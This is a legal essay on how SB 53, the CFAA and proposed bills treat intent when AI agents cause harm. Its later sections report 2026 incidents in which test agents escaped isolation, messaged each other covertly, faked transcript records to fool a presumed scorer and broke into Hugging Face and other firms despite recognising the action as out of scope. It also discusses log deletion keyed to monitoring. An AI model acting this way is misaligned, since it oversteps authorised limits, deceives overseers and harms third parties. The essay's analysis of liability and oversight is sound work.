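An objective test makes more sense in SB 53, where it mostly triggers paperwork and where a subjective test would reward developers for not looking for risks. The developer who ignored warnings (version B of the hospital case) and the one who should have noticed the danger (C) both face a foreseeable risk. The careful developer (D) may face one too without being negligent, because some foreseeable risk can remain after every reasonable precaution. The test excludes only disasters that no reasonable developer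 could have anticipated.

That exclusion carries over into SB 53's reporting rules. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and a risk nobody could have foreseen isn't a catastrophic risk under the statute. A developer might still have to report an unforeseeable failure that killed someone, as a loss of control, but it could argue that it doesn't have to report one that destroyed $2 billion of property and hurt nobody. This is a flaw in an early-warning system, because other companies most need to hear about unforeseen failures. Reporting such a failure would also make it hard for competitors to claim later that the same failure was unforeseeable.

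SB 53 also contains a test of what the developer believed, though outside the definition. According to AGORA's copy of the text, the ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't apply to a statement that was both made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer who sincerely but carelessly called the hospital agent safe could therefore still face a penalty.

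### If a human had done it

The hospital shutdown is large enough for SB 53, but it must also involve one of the listed categories of conduct. One category covers what a model does with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That conduct must be either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

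Killing someone is murder only if the killer had a sufficiently guilty state of mind, usually an intention to kill or something close to it. Theft also has a mental element, as the bomb-casings case, *Morissette*, shows. So to apply the clause, a court has to imagine a human doing what the model did and then decide what that human was thinking, which it could do in at least four ways.

| The imagined human's state of mind | Result |
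|---|---|
| None | Nothing qualifies, because a killing without a guilty mind isn't murder |
| Whatever the crime requires | Every unsupervised killing qualifies, including a pure accident |
| Whatever a jury would infer from the same conduct | The result depends on what the agent did and what information it had |
| The developer's own | Only a developer who wanted the disaster, or something close to it, qualifies |

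The first option makes the clause useless, and the last turns an effects-based definition into an intent-based one, so the choice is between assuming the guilty mind and inferring it from the agent's behavior.

One could reasonably argue that legislators used the names of crimes as shorthand for familiar harms, with "murder" standing for killing people and "theft" for taking their property. The act also tells courts to construe it liberally, which supports this reading. But a legislature that meant "killing" could have written "killing", and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SB 53 as much narrower than the bill it replaced.

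The California Legislature's earlier *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) made the mental element explicit. It covered conduct that, if committed by a human, would be a crime that "requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". This excluded regulatory offences that require no fault, but still included far more crimes than SB 53's list does.

If a human contractor shut down the hospital's servers, wrongly believing that nobody used them, and killed 60 patients, that wouldn't be murder. It could be manslaughter if the contractor was grossly negligent, which would have been enough under SB 1047 but isn't on SB 53's list. The shutdown might still be a cyberattack, although that may also depend on permission and intent under hacking statutes.

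The requirement that nobody supervised the model also has the odd effect of excluding some deliberate crimes. A thief who directs an agent step by step is exercising meaningful human oversight, so the clause doesn't cover the theft, even if his intent is plain. The clause probably does cover it if he gives the agent one instruction and leaves it to run unsupervised. Other laws apply to the thief in both cases, but a developer assessing catastrophic risk could leave out the supervised theft.

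### Evading and deceiving

SB 53's remaining category of conduct is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Elsewhere the statute uses the more neutral phrase "loss of control", which suggests that evading means something more. If the hospital agent kept running because the computer meant to stop it had crashed, its developer would have lost control of it. "Evading" would be the natural word if the agent had instead copied itself to another server after an operator tried to stop it.

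The incident definition goes further and is written in the language of purpose. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer "to subvert" controls or monitoring. It exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so whether deception counts also depends on the evaluator's purpose.

A regulator could apply words like "deception" without deciding whether models have minds. Suppose an agent deletes its logs in 40 of 100 test runs when the logs would reveal a forbidden action, but in only 2 of 100 when they would reveal nothing. The deletions depend on what monitors would see, which is good evidence of deception in any sense a regulator needs. If the agent deleted its logs in 40 of 100 runs under both conditions, it would more likely just have a general tendency to delete files.

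The next table shows whose state of mind each clause still depends on. It assumes a court would infer the imagined human's state of mind from the model's behavior.

| Clause | Developer | User | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Foreseeable and material risk" | Replaced by what a reasonable developer would foresee | Dropped | Dropped |
| Expert help with weapons | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Conduct that would be a listed crime | Dropped | Dropped | Kept, through the imagined human |
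| SB 1047's version of that clause | Dropped | Dropped | Kept, down to gross negligence |
| Evading control | Dropped | Dropped | Kept, on the natural reading |
| Deceptive techniques | Dropped, except for the purpose of an evaluation | Dropped | Kept |
| False statements about risk | Kept, as good faith | Not relevant | Not relevant |

California's legislators therefore removed intent mostly from the people, who certainly have intentions, and kept it for the model, which may not.

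### Ayres and Balkin's risky agents

One response is to stop looking for intentions in the model. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) compare AI programs to agents that act on people's behalf and create risks, but don't have intentions as humans do. If liability required an intention, a company could escape it by using a program instead of an employee. They therefore propose holding the people who design, deploy and use these programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care.

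Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why the law considers people's mental states. They think the best reason is liberty. Someone who fears punishment for an honest mistake may avoid saying or doing lawful things. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for instance, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats online had some awareness of how others would take his words. A program has no liberty to protect, and fear of punishment doesn't affect its output.

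One proposal keeps a limited role for intention. Where a legal rule requires it, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. This is close to a rule that English law abandoned for humans. Applied to SB 53, the presumption would make any foreseeable unsupervised killing count as murder. That may be acceptable when the only consequence is that a company must write a risk assessment, but it would be a poor basis for blame because it treats an agent that killed people as part of its plan the same as one that killed them by mistake.

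The liberty argument also weakens when a human faces punishment, because a developer, unlike a model, has liberty to lose. Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money. If prosecutors had to prove only unreasonable conduct for crimes that now require recklessness or purpose, people could go to prison for oversights.

Other critics doubt that there will always be a human to hold responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who writes that AI agents sometimes act with "no identifiable human" in the position that bears responsibility. This is a serious problem when an anonymous person launches an agent from a downloaded model, but less so under SB 53, whose duties fall on a few large, easily identified companies.

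*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) criticizes legal scholars for applying a "duck test", treating software as a legal agent because it looks and acts like one. The warning about vocabulary is fair, but Ayres and Balkin say explicitly that the programs aren't the responsible actors, so their proposal would still hold without the word "agent".

### Giving systems a functional intent

The alternative is to define intention so that a machine can have it. Ashton's definition of direct intent, the strongest kind, draws on criminal law and doesn't require consciousness. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

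- It could have acted differently.
- It could observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, its action could cause the result.
- It aimed at the result, or could have done something else that it estimated was less likely to cause it.

Any step necessary to reach an intended result is intended too. Ashton adds a separate category, oblique intent, for side effects that the agent considers almost certain, which is roughly the Model Penal Code's "knowledge". In his version of the plane-bomb example, the bomber only wants the insurance money, and the bomb is unreliable, with say a 5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably live, but they will almost certainly die if the plan works, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths.

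Oblique intent would be the important category for the hospital agent. If the agent predicted that shutting down the servers would stop the ventilators, it obliquely intended the patients' deaths, even if its aim was to save money. It did not obliquely intend them if it had no information connecting the servers to patients.

Some formal definitions of intent exclude side effects. Under *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intends only the results it desires, so neither the passengers' deaths nor the patients' would count as intended. This is a large omission for anyone worried about catastrophes, because Ashton expects algorithms to do criminal harm more often as a side effect than as a goal. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), he revises two earlier formal definitions to deal with such cases.

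Ashton's definition may include too much. A delivery robot that crosses a road is more likely to hit someone than one that stays parked. If the robot's software estimates both risks, a collision meets all four conditions, so the definition counts it as "directly intended". Ashton admits that a vehicle built to avoid every such result might never leave the garage, but he argues that courts infer people's aims from their choices in much the same way.

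The definition can also be too narrow, because it relies on the agent's own predictions. Some systems learn which actions earn rewards without predicting what those actions will do. Ashton also warns that an algorithm might come to misjudge the probability of harm in a way that avoids a finding of intent. A law based on his definition would therefore also need an objective standard, something like Ayres and Balkin's reasonable care.

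Gervais and Nay use a looser test in *The Phantom Agent* (2026). They describe legal intent as a tool for assigning responsibility, and point out that courts already attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. They would weigh five factors: how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where it is deployed. A system might meet the test for a civil claim but not for a crime. They reject criminal guilt for machines and would instead prosecute humans who recklessly deploy them.

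Two of these factors seem out of place. Opacity isn't evidence that a system had a purpose, though it is a good reason to make the company explain the system. And a scheduling error in a hospital is no more intentional than the same error elsewhere.

Gervais and Nay support their approach with two experiments. In 50 trials, an agent had to build server software while the environment produced errors such as missing files and blocked permissions. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over software licences, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions. The negotiation result is more relevant to SB 53 because the agents made false statements to pursue the goals they were given. But an AI coding tool designed, ran and initially evaluated both experiments with little human direction, so the results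 need independent replication.

Gervais and Nay criticise Ayres and Balkin for denying that machines have intentions, but their positions differ little in practice. Both would sometimes attribute intentions to AI systems, and both would hold humans responsible. They disagree mainly about whether a system's persistence and adaptability should count as evidence of intent.

Some writers connect a system's intent to its makers more directly. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats the goal a developer built into a system as evidence of the developer's own state of mind. A reward for getting around copyright protections would suggest intent to infringe, while an instruction to maximise engagement "at all costs" might suggest recklessness. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) would attribute intent to the system based on side effects its designer knew about or outcomes that were reasonably foreseeable.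 These methods could help a court judge a developer, but in a definition of catastrophe they would bring back the developer intent that legislators had left out.

*Law-Following AI* (2025) instead proposes imposing legal duties directly on AI agents, without making them legal persons. A statute could then refer to an agent breaking the law, without referring to a hypothetical human. But many laws depend on what the lawbreaker knew, so courts would still need evidence of what an agent "knew".

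### Evidence from an agent's reasoning

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, which looks like better evidence of mental state than any human defendant provides. With a human, prosecutors rely on direct or circumstantial evidence, or on proof that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts, according to Just Security. With an agent, an investigator might simply read a line such as "the bank will only pay if I say the goods arrived".

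In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, the blogger profhoffman warns against taking an agent's written reasoning at face value, because it may not describe what produced the agent's behavior. He distinguishes a record of what an agent did, such as its instructions, permissions and tool calls, from a trustworthy account of why it did it. Companies are getting good at the first, but he isn't sure the second exists for most current models.

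For this reason, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) claims only that an agent "shows evidence of intending something", and states how much evidence there is and how confident the assessment is. The same approach is sensible for an agent's written reasoning. A line about deceiving the bank should count as stronger evidence of intent if the agent behaves differently when the lie would be useless.

*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that when records are missing, courts could draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled the logging. This would stop companies from benefiting by keeping poor records, but a missing log is evidence about the company and doesn't show whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

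### A false message that moves $2 billion

Suppose an oil trader's AI agent tells a buyer's bank that a group of cargoes has passed inspection, when nobody has inspected them. The bank releases $2 billion, which the trader uses to pay its debts before collapsing, and the buyer never gets the money back. No human supervised the agent or told it to lie. The loss is twice SB 53's threshold, but is it "theft by false pretense"?

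Ashton quotes a four-part English test for deceit in civil cases. Someone must make a factual claim, know that it is false and intend the victim to act on it, and the victim must act on it and suffer a loss. The Californian crime differs in detail but also requires intentional deception. The false statement and the loss are easy to establish here. Whether the agent "knew" and "intended" depends on how the message came about.

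| How the message came about | Would a human in the same position be a thief? |
|---|---|
| The trader's database wrongly listed the cargoes as inspected | No, because the human would have believed the message |
| The database was correct, the bank refused two truthful requests, and the agent then changed its message | Probably |
| The agent never checked, and wrote the sentence because payment requests usually contain it | Unclear, since the human would have had no idea whether it was true |

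In the first row, no human or machine meant to deceive anyone. If a court infers the imagined human's state of mind from the conduct, a $2 billion loss falls outside this clause. The evasion clause probably wouldn't cover it either, because the agent was doing its job. If the court instead assumes a guilty mind, this clause covers the loss and a database error counts as theft.

Under Ayres and Balkin's presumption, a court could presume that the agent intended the bank's payment, because the payment was a foreseeable consequence of the message. The presumption can't establish that the agent knew the message was false. Whether anyone had inspected the cargoes was already settled when the agent wrote the message, so it wasn't a consequence of anything the agent did. Their other approach would examine whether the trader acted reasonably in letting an agent certify cargoes without a check. That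 might give the buyer a claim under rules on negligence and strict liability, but it wouldn't make the loss a theft.

A court could also consider what the programmer knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Ashton describes, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a software failure. Singapore's Court of Appeal examined what the programmer had known when he set that price months earlier. Nobody proved he knew that a counterparty would accept it only by mistake, so the court upheld the trades. It relied on the programs always giving the same output for the same input. An AI agent that has learned its behavior is different, and its programmers have probably never heard of the oil cargoes. A court that considered only what they knew would almost always find no deceit.

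The uncertainty also affects what developers must assess before release. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 simulated payments, and the agent sends a false message in 20 of them but had the correct information in 5 of those 20. If the clause requires inferring a guilty mind, the developer could treat the other 15 as outside the clause, even though a real bank would lose just as much money in those cases.

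Legislators could avoid this by describing the conduct without naming a crime, for example as "causing a loss of property through a false statement". This would cover honest mistakes, including some ordinary software errors, but the $1 billion threshold would exclude nearly all of them. A legislature that wanted to cover only deception could specify the evidence required, such as a message that contradicted the agent's records.

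## The AI agent intrusions of 2026 and hacking law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Several similar break-ins came to light over the next three months. US hacking law depends heavily on intent, so these cases show what happens when software causes real harm that no person intended.

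### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of secret data, called the "flag", as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test in a sealed environment, without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, to measure the models' full abilities. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some are probably impossible.

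Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research.) Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, though OpenAI had never set up such a check. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

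Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own code in 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system and gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, but gave no dollar figure for the loss. There are no reports of anyone being hurt.

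OpenAI's instructions ruled out what the agents did. The company told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target and warned that any other method would fail. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), published three weeks before those findings, described the agents as doing literally what their developers had asked, by any means necessary, although OpenAI had restricted the means they could use.

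### What OpenAI knew beforehand

The agents had been getting out of bounds for two months before the attack. The table follows OpenAI's own chronology.

| Dates | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–26 | Left notes for one another in the package store and eventually used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access around May 26 |
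| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the store | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that stopping the test wasn't required |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the compromise, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
| July 7 | | Restarted its cyber tests |
| July 8–13 | Found a new weakness, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face | Didn't connect its agents with the attack until July 20 |

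Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The question is whether OpenAI resembles the developer in the hospital case who ignored explicit warnings (version B) or the one who should have noticed the danger (version C).

Version B would be recklessness. By July 5, responders knew that test agents had taken control of an internal system, and OpenAI resumed testing two days later. Agents had also used strangers' Hugging Face credentials in May, though OpenAI may have learned this only afterwards. But the company had blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and there is a good public reason to measure dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the agents' message board.

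On the published facts, C looks easier to prove than B. A prosecutor arguing for B would want the messages in which somebody approved the restart, to see whether that person understood the risk to other companies. The independent investigation can't settle this because it examined the agents' reasoning but not OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the public knows much more about what the agents were thinking than about what the staff were thinking. The evidence about the agents is also limited, because the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts.

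### Break-ins by other companies' models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems in six of those runs, starting in April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The instructions set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

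The three models behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
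- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Meta also blamed a "misconfiguration" after one of its models reached the internet during testing and hacked another company. Google made a similar disclosure, according to the Associated Press report *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* in the Los Angeles Times. In late September, news broke that OpenAI's models had accessed Australian government systems. Johnson (2026) cites this in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* as a sign of how routine such incidents have come to seem.

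### Did California's reporting duty apply?

None of these break-ins is reported to have come near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They otherwise resemble the conduct California's SB 53 describes, which includes cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human supervision. Developers must also report four kinds of "critical safety incidents", some of which can be much smaller.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Hugging Face break-in |
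|---|---|
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No, because the harm was too small |
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its numerical parameters), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but no injury is reported |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably yes |

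The argument for the last kind starts with the transcripts, at least 96 of which (about 7%) contained faked records of what the agent had done. But Wijk and colleagues found only small-scale experiments with this technique, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never a person. A regulator would have to decide whether deceiving a scorer subverts a developer's "controls or monitoring".

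SB 53's exemption for evaluations designed to elicit deception probably doesn't help OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. OpenAI would also struggle to deny that the incident demonstrated increased risk, since its own report describes the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

A duty to report therefore probably existed, but oddly, it seems to depend on the agents' attempt to cheat the scorer. If the same 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face without that attempt, none of the four kinds of reportable incident would clearly apply. They also don't clearly apply to Anthropic's three incidents, since its models attacked third parties without deceiving Anthropic. The federal FRONTIER Act's broader definition would avoid this problem.

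The OECD's definition is easier to meet. Its online monitor classifies the break-in described in *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (OECD, 2026) as an incident because it harmed property and an organisation's assets. Software generates these labels, and they aren't the OECD's official view.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the testing exclusion

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require developers of the most expensive models to keep the ability to slow down or stop them. Developers would also have to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company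 that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.) It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the research model that carried out most of the attack was for internal use. Fox News concluded that the break-in would "probably not" have triggered the bill, even though the break-in had helped win support for it.

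A counter-argument is that the incident *began* in structured testing but *occurred* outside it, because the test took place in OpenAI's sealed environment and Hugging Face's servers were never part of it. This applies at least where the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers. The wording doesn't settle whether this argument is right.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since testers try to make models misbehave and treating each success as an emergency would discourage them. The U.S. House draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything, so its drafters were probably thinking of tests that stay contained. Congress could keep the purpose and close the gap by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test environment. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and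 Lieu was pressing for a vote before the new Congress convened in January.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, element by element

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), at section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code. Its clauses don't ask how many people a hack killed. They combine an act, such as accessing a computer without authorization, with a result and one or more mental states. These are the most relevant ones:

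| Clause | Required act | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(2) | Intentional access without authorization | Obtaining information |
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program, code or command | Damage, caused intentionally |
| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorization | Damage, caused recklessly |
| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorization | Damage and loss, with no mental state required |

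Several elements are easy to establish for Hugging Face. The law protects practically any computer connected to the internet. The agents had no permission to enter, and they obtained information.

Damage is slightly harder to show, because the Act defines it as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems, and copying a file may do neither. But the agents also ran their own programs and changed a private code repository. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, so what Hugging Face spent on repairs and investigation would count.

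The difficulty is finding a person with the required mental state. Clause (A) doesn't mention access, but a person must knowingly send the harmful code and intend the damage. The agents sent the code, and no OpenAI employee is known to have wanted any damage.

Clause (B) looks more promising for a prosecutor because it requires only recklessness about the damage, but it begins "intentionally accesses", so the break-in must still be intentional. It covers, for example, a hacker who breaks in to look around and carelessly crashes the system. Mondaq (2026) describes the clause as a "built-in recklessness standard". On this theory, a company could be liable for running a model built to exploit software, with its safeguards disabled and a restricted route to the internet. But a company that carelessly lets its agents escape is reckless about the break-in, which clause (B) doesn't cover. Clause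 (C) also requires an intentional break-in, although it requires no fault about the damage.

Two cases that Mondaq cites in support of liability have the same weakness. Both defendants meant their code to reach other people's machines, while OpenAI built an environment meant to keep its agents in. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers and did damage without further instructions from him. He hadn't wanted the damage, but he had written the program to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the carmaker allegedly damaged vehicles with a software update that it had sent to them on purpose.

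Justice Department policy is another obstacle to prosecution. Johnson quotes its requirement that prosecutors be ready to prove the defendant knew, "at the time of the defendant's conduct", the facts that made the access unauthorized. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

### Who accessed the computer?

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents under the CFAA, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose web browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, but Perplexity kept sending it. A lower court had ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

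The Ninth Circuit lifted that order. It concluded that when a customer gives the assistant a task, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The court took the same view of California's equivalent statute. It was deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the ruling was limited to the facts presented.

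The opinion, as excerpted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), says the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction. That fact matters a great deal for the laboratory cases, because Perplexity's assistant goes to Amazon when a customer asks for something there, while nobody asked OpenAI's agents to go to Hugging Face.

The ruling could help either side in a case against OpenAI. If a tool never accesses anything, a person must have, and the obvious candidate is the user who gave it a task. In a laboratory test, that user is the developer. But the developer could answer that it directed the agent to a different computer, so it didn't intentionally access the victim's. If a court accepted both points, nobody would be liable for the break-in under this Act. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, traces this problem to hacking law's assumption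 that a human intended the break-in.

For an agent already on sale, the ruling tends to protect the developer and leave the customer exposed to liability. If a hospital employee told an agent to collect records from a competitor's private database, the employee would be the one who accessed it under the ruling.

### Replacing "AI agent" with "employee"

At a Senate hearing around the end of September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested taking any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt", Johnson reports.

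Ohm's comparison works because US law can hold a company criminally responsible for what its employees do at work, if they act at least partly for the company's benefit. If hundreds of employees knew an attack was out of scope and carried it out anyway, the case against the company would be straightforward. A company that used software instead of employees might avoid that liability, a loophole Ayres and Balkin wanted to close with objective standards.

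But prosecutors can attribute an employee's guilty mind to the company, and it is doubtful whether an AI agent has one they could attribute. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that even if an agent acted intentionally, its intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

The experiment also gives a different result for Anthropic. An employee whose manager had said that everything on the network was simulated would have a defence much like the one in *Morissette*, the bomb-casings case. That defence would weaken once the employee realised the target was real. The employee standing in for Opus 4.7 would then be in legal trouble for carrying on, whereas the one standing in for the research model stopped.

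Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He also doubted that amending the statute would solve the problem, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, was more open to charges. He said the department had statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and might want to make an example of a company whose agent caused substantial damage. Prosecutors would still have to show that the access was intentional.

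As Zweiback's remark suggests, the size of the harm can also influence whether prosecutors pursue a case, even if it isn't an element of the crime. Techdirt quotes a similar suggestion that charges would be easier to bring if an attack had disrupted critical infrastructure, or if the developer were Chinese, though nationality has nothing to do with effects or fault.

FBI director Kash Patel has taken the narrowest position. In September he told Congress that the bureau, given its limited resources, needed to pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That covers the developer in version A of the hospital case, who wanted the disaster, but not the other three. Patel was describing the bureau's priorities, not interpreting the CFAA. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more broadly that his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke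 criminal law.

A June executive order had already directed prosecutors to prioritise cases of hacking with AI. Hugging Face reported the attack to the authorities, but by late September the FBI had not announced an investigation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened a congressional investigation.

### Does repetition create knowledge?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could claim it didn't know its agents might do this. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju would treat another as at least "knowing".

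His argument depends on when companies learned of the incidents, which can be long after they happened. Anthropic's models broke into other systems as early as April, but Anthropic found out only in July. The industry became generally aware with OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, although OpenAI itself had earlier warnings.

"Knowledge" under the Model Penal Code also requires knowing that something almost certainly will happen, not just that it can. Anthropic's 141,006 runs included six break-ins, or about one in 23,500, so no single run was likely to cause one. But companies run tests in bulk. If conditions stayed the same and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one more break-in would be about 4% over 1,000 more runs and above 99% over another 141,006. At that larger scale, a company that changed nothing could hardly deny knowing that a break-in would happen.

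Companies do change their practices. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, so the old rate of break-ins is a poor guide to later runs. Four of the six break-ins also came from the same test, which makes the assumption of independence doubtful. The CFAA requires *intentional* access, so even a company that expected a break-in could argue that it was trying to prevent one. Repeated break-ins are much better evidence of recklessness or negligence than of intent, but recklessness and negligence are what the current statute covers least well.

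Mondaq advises companies to record their risk assessment, containment measures and approvals whenever they reduce safeguards for a test, because a documented analysis can be a defence to recklessness. But a memo that identifies a danger can also help the prosecution by proving that somebody was aware of it, so it protects the company only if the reasons for going ahead were good.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

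In October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill aimed at this gap. According to MeriTalk, the AI Agent Accountability Act would set separate standards for the people who run agents and the people who build them:

- An *operator* would come under provisions of the CFAA for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A *developer* would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, if it knew or had reason to know that the agent was capable of hacking.

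The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either from committing or attempting hacking offences.

The knowledge requirement seems easy to meet for operators, since people usually know when they are running an agent. "Recklessly" is more difficult because, in MeriTalk's summary, it describes the agent. If the bill has the same wording, a court would have to decide how software can consciously disregard a risk. It would be clearer to ask whether the operator was reckless in running the agent.

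The developer standard avoids that problem because it does not depend on what the agent intended. It also drops the requirement of intentional access. A company that tests its models' hacking abilities has reason to know about them, so most cases would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. In OpenAI's case, the question would be whether the repairs of July 5 and 6 were good enough to justify restarting on July 7. In a laboratory test the same company is both operator and developer, so prosecutors could try either standard.

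Hawley has given the example of an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room. The table compares the likely results for the developer if that agent had escaped from a test and broken into the hospital's network from outside.

| Developer | CFAA today | AI Agent Accountability Act |
|---|---|---|
| A: wanted the disaster | Liable | Liable |
| B: ignored explicit warnings | Doubtful, because it didn't intend the break-in | Liable, if better safeguards were reasonable |
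| C: should have noticed | Not liable | Liable, possibly criminally |
| D: took all reasonable care | Not liable | Not liable |

The change for B is the bill's main appeal. The change for C is more controversial because "had reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" are negligence terms, and Murphy says that company heads should "develop responsibly or face prison time". Congress could limit criminal liability to gross negligence, as the Model Penal Code does, and leave ordinary carelessness to civil claims.

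The bill is easy to confuse with Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Warner introduced his bill on the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, and that he cited the incident, but his bill's full title concerns access, gatekeepers and "nondiscriminatory transfer". President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, opposes Hawley and Murphy's proposal. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, their proposal had only until January to pass.

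## What an outcome can and cannot show about fault

If Congress adopted a standard like the one in the AI Agent Accountability Act, a prosecutor would have to show that a developer's safeguards were unreasonable. The first evidence would usually be the disaster itself, and how much it proves depends on how often developers with reasonable safeguards also have disasters.

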